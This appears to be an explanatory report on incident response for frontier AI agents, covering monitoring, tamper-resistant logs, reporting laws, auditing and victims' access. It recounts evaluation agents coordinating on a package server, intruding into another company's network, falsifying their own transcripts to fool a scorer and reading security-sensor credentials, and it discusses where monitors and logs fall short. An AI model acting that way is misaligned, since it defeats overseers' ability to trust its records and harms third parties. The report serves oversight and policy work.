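The port sweep that OpenAI detected on 27 June would prove little by itself, because the agents were taking a hacking test. But that day the responders also found that agents were exchanging messages and getting into OpenAI's network, which wasn't among their assigned targets. Those facts clearly made the event a control incident under the October definition.

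The wording of the definition could still matter during an incident. NSA's (2026) announcement of the guidance lists unsanctioned network activity as an example, but describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". An on-call responder who had read only the announcement might have argued that nothing outside OpenAI had been affected yet, but the guidance itself rules out that argument.

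The agencies want companies to settle such questions in advance by defining indicators, criteria and severity scores for both kinds of event. They leave further work on severity scores for later, so two companies could currently score the same port sweep differently. OpenAI's new escalation rules are one attempt to address this problem.

### Monitors and evidence

Three of the ten practices are directly about telemetry: monitoring for unexpected activity, validating and securing the monitors, and collecting, retaining and analysing evidence. Several preparatory measures also affect what needs monitoring. Developers should restrict agents to a list of permitted network addresses where possible, and route any access the agents need through a monitored gateway. They should also map the places where an agent could store something for later, communicate without permission, copy model weights or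 run a model unmonitored.

A gateway helps because it produces a record that the agent doesn't write. OpenAI's package server was in effect a gateway without the monitoring.

Johnson reports that the agencies also recommend outside monitoring tools to check that models don't use tools or privileges they shouldn't have, and caution against relying solely on AI systems to watch other AI systems. But Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on AI monitors in their test environments because of the volume of telemetry.

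Humans can't replace AI monitors because there are too many transcripts to read. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. At one minute each, reading them all would have occupied about 4,000 people for a year, and reading only the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged would have occupied 77. Humans can still check random samples, plant cases with known answers and investigate the most serious alerts.

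The agencies advise having both humans and AI systems test controls before relying on them. They would allow an AI system to run these tests only where its out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. This condition is sensible because a model asked to find weaknesses in a sandbox may use one to escape.

Hoefer says companies should preserve the evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and write an after-action report. The logs need protection because some of OpenAI's agents falsified tool calls in their own transcripts, and others read credentials for the company's security sensors. A developer could send each record to a separate machine as soon as it is made, using a credential that can add entries but can't change or delete them. This protects records after they are written, but it doesn't help if the agent controls the program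 that writes them.

Single-use infrastructure, which the agencies recommend, can hinder investigations. The developer discards each machine after a task so that notes left by agents don't persist, but this also deletes the machine's local logs unless the developer has copied them elsewhere. OpenAI's move to a rebuilt package server in July cleared the message board, which removed both a means of coordination and a source of evidence.

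Executives should also be involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks. At OpenAI, evaluations resumed on 7 July while the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board. Their approval would have meant little unless someone had told them about it first.

The White House has used stronger language than the agencies. According to Hoefer, its new Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a disclosure process. The demand doesn't have the force of a statute, but developers that want government contracts have good reason to comply.

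### Laws that require reports

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes continuous information sharing among developers, researchers and governments from incident reporting, which is formal notification to a designated authority. Near-misses like the note of 12 May suit information sharing because they are numerous and ambiguous. The laws in Europe, California and New York cover incident reporting, and they set a much higher threshold than the October guidance does.

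The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its category for the most capable models, to track, document and report serious incidents. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance, adds deadlines. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to bring it closer to California's law, does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

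| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Must developers log a particular signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Without undue delay | No |
| EU Code of Practice | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms | No, but they keep incident documentation for at least five years |
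| California's SB 53 | Injury or death from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Largely the same as in California | 72 hours | No |

Of these laws, California's comes closest to naming a signal that telemetry could show, with its trigger for deception. The trigger applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

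The July intrusion at Hugging Face injured nobody, so this trigger may be the only one that could have applied to it. Some agents had practised falsifying their transcripts to fool a scorer, and ExploitGym was a test of hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could have argued that the attempts were small and had not affected its monitors' logs. California's incident rules may therefore not have required a report of an attack by about 700 agents on another company.

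The European rules fit better in one respect, because the Code mentions cybersecurity breaches. However, the Act regulates models that a company places on the EU market, and about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, so OpenAI could have disputed whether the duty covered them. The October guidance avoids this problem by covering development and evaluation as well as use. SB 53 also covers some internal use, since large developers must regularly send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from that use.

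A short deadline matters most if the event is reportable early. If OpenAI had been obliged to report what its responders found on 27 June, a 72-hour limit would have required a report to a regulator by 30 June, 11 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. With a 15-day limit, the report could have arrived on 12 July, the day after the break-in. None of the laws clearly required a report on 27 June, when the agents had not yet hurt anyone or broken into another company.

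The deadlines also generally start when the developer discovers the incident or learns that its model was involved. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay of roughly two months. A 15-day limit starting on discovery would barely have shortened that delay, because most of it passed before Anthropic detected the tip.

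When developers don't have to log specific things, a company with poor monitoring can have fewer incidents to report. If two developers' agents each cause ten reportable incidents a year, and one developer detects nine while the other detects two, the second looks safer in the regulator's statistics. It has also met the reporting deadline for every incident it found. Regulators could partly correct for this by asking each company what share of its agents' activity it monitors and how long after the first relevant record it discovered each incident.

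### Keeping records without keeping everything

Old records help investigators because incidents often come to light late. On 19 July, OpenAI received the alert that led to the right response. If it had deleted its logs after 60 days, it would already have lost everything from before 20 May, including the records of the first stray file and the first message between agents. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its cyber incidents.

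Privacy is the main argument for deleting records sooner. European data protection law requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and a customer's prompts may contain medical notes or legal advice. Some business customers therefore choose zero-retention contracts, which leave the company with no text to search later, even if it builds a much better classifier.

Keeping text only when a classifier flags it, as Anthropic does under some of these agreements, is a reasonable compromise for known dangers. It helps much less with new ones, because if the classifier misses an attack, the developer also loses the evidence of the miss.

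A developer could instead keep less revealing records for longer, such as the time of each tool call, the tool used and the address contacted. In the visa case, a series of submissions to the State Department's website would have stood out without anyone reading the forms. Such records wouldn't have exposed EchoLeak, which sent the stolen details out through a Microsoft Teams address. That attack also showed that addresses can contain private data, so the developer would have to shorten them. Customers could store the full text and release it after an incident, but this wouldn't help if the customer was the attacker.

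The privacy objection is weaker for the activity that the October guidance mainly covers, because training runs and evaluations usually involve no customer conversations. But their logs can contain other people's secrets. The records of the July intrusion included working credentials from Hugging Face, so an investigator given unedited copies would have received them too.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring and evidence collection among its areas for future work, along with clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Clear responsibilities matter when an agent runs on a customer's machine and the model runs on the developer's, because each party may assume the other is keeping the log.

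### Auditors and trade secrets

Developers also withhold telemetry to protect their business and their defences. A transcript of a training run can show a competitor how a model learned, and a description of what a monitor misses can help an attacker. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for letting outsiders check such material. It argues that publishing more can't replace these checks, because many details should stay confidential. It proposes that independent auditors examine the private records and publish their conclusions, much as financial auditors do.

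The proposal has four "assurance levels", from AAL-1, where auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, to AAL-4, where they could rule out materially significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues equate AAL-1 with the best current practice and recommend it as a baseline. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon, which would require auditors to have more access to private information and rely less on the company's statements. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible.

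To protect secrets, a company could show some records only to part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. It could also have an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. This is risky, as METR's reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol shows, because that model had taken part in the attack it was reading about. Auditors could reduce the risk by choosing the model themselves and checking its summaries against a random sample of the originals.

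An audit's findings would also expire when the assumptions behind them stopped being true. Periodic reviews would cover slow-changing things such as safety culture, and automated monitoring would cover fast-changing ones such as software settings. A serious incident or new release would trigger a further review. An annual audit completed the day before Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap began would have been misleading for most of the following year.

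Some contributors to the proposal work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could carry out the audits, so they have an interest in its adoption. That is a reason to take auditor independence seriously, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. If a developer pays its auditor and can choose another one next year, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, standardising contracts so that companies can't seek out a favourable auditor, and requiring a waiting period before staff move between auditors and developers. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

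NIST, NSA and CISA likewise advise developers to work with independent external auditors, but do not require it. Some critics quoted by Johnson say that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too much on a few little-known research groups, such as METR and Redwood, and ask why the companies don't hire established incident-response firms. Those firms have more experience with network intrusions, while METR and Redwood have more with models that might behave differently when they know someone is watching, and the July incident called for both kinds of experience.

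Fear of lawsuits is another reason to keep records private. Hoefer points out that a candid report may state exactly what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which would interest plaintiffs and prosecutors as well as safety researchers. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, but the exemption doesn't stop a court from ordering a company to produce its own logs. A company that expects such an order may investigate less thoroughly or write down less of what it finds.

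### What victims can find out

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the October guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed, which is partly fair. In the guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to coordinate with affected parties and to set up channels through which third parties can report incidents to them. Such a channel could have helped in July, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer while Hugging Face was still trying to identify its attacker. But the guidance is voluntary and addresses developers, so it gives victims no right to see any record. The reports that the EU and the two states require go to public authorities.

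Victims need much less information from a developer than auditors do. A company that an agent has broken into mainly wants to know when the agent was in its systems, which ones it reached, what it copied and which credentials it still holds. A developer can extract these facts from tool-call and network logs without revealing its model's reasoning or training methods. Protecting trade secrets is therefore a poor reason to withhold these facts from a victim, though the developer would need to remove data stolen from anyone else.

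Even a prompt notification may come too late to stop an intrusion. OpenAI's agents spread across Hugging Face's clusters in under 13 hours, while the shortest reporting deadline in the EU's Code is two days. Victims therefore have to limit the damage using their own telemetry. CISA has since issued guidance urging government agencies and critical infrastructure operators to contain such intrusions faster (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).
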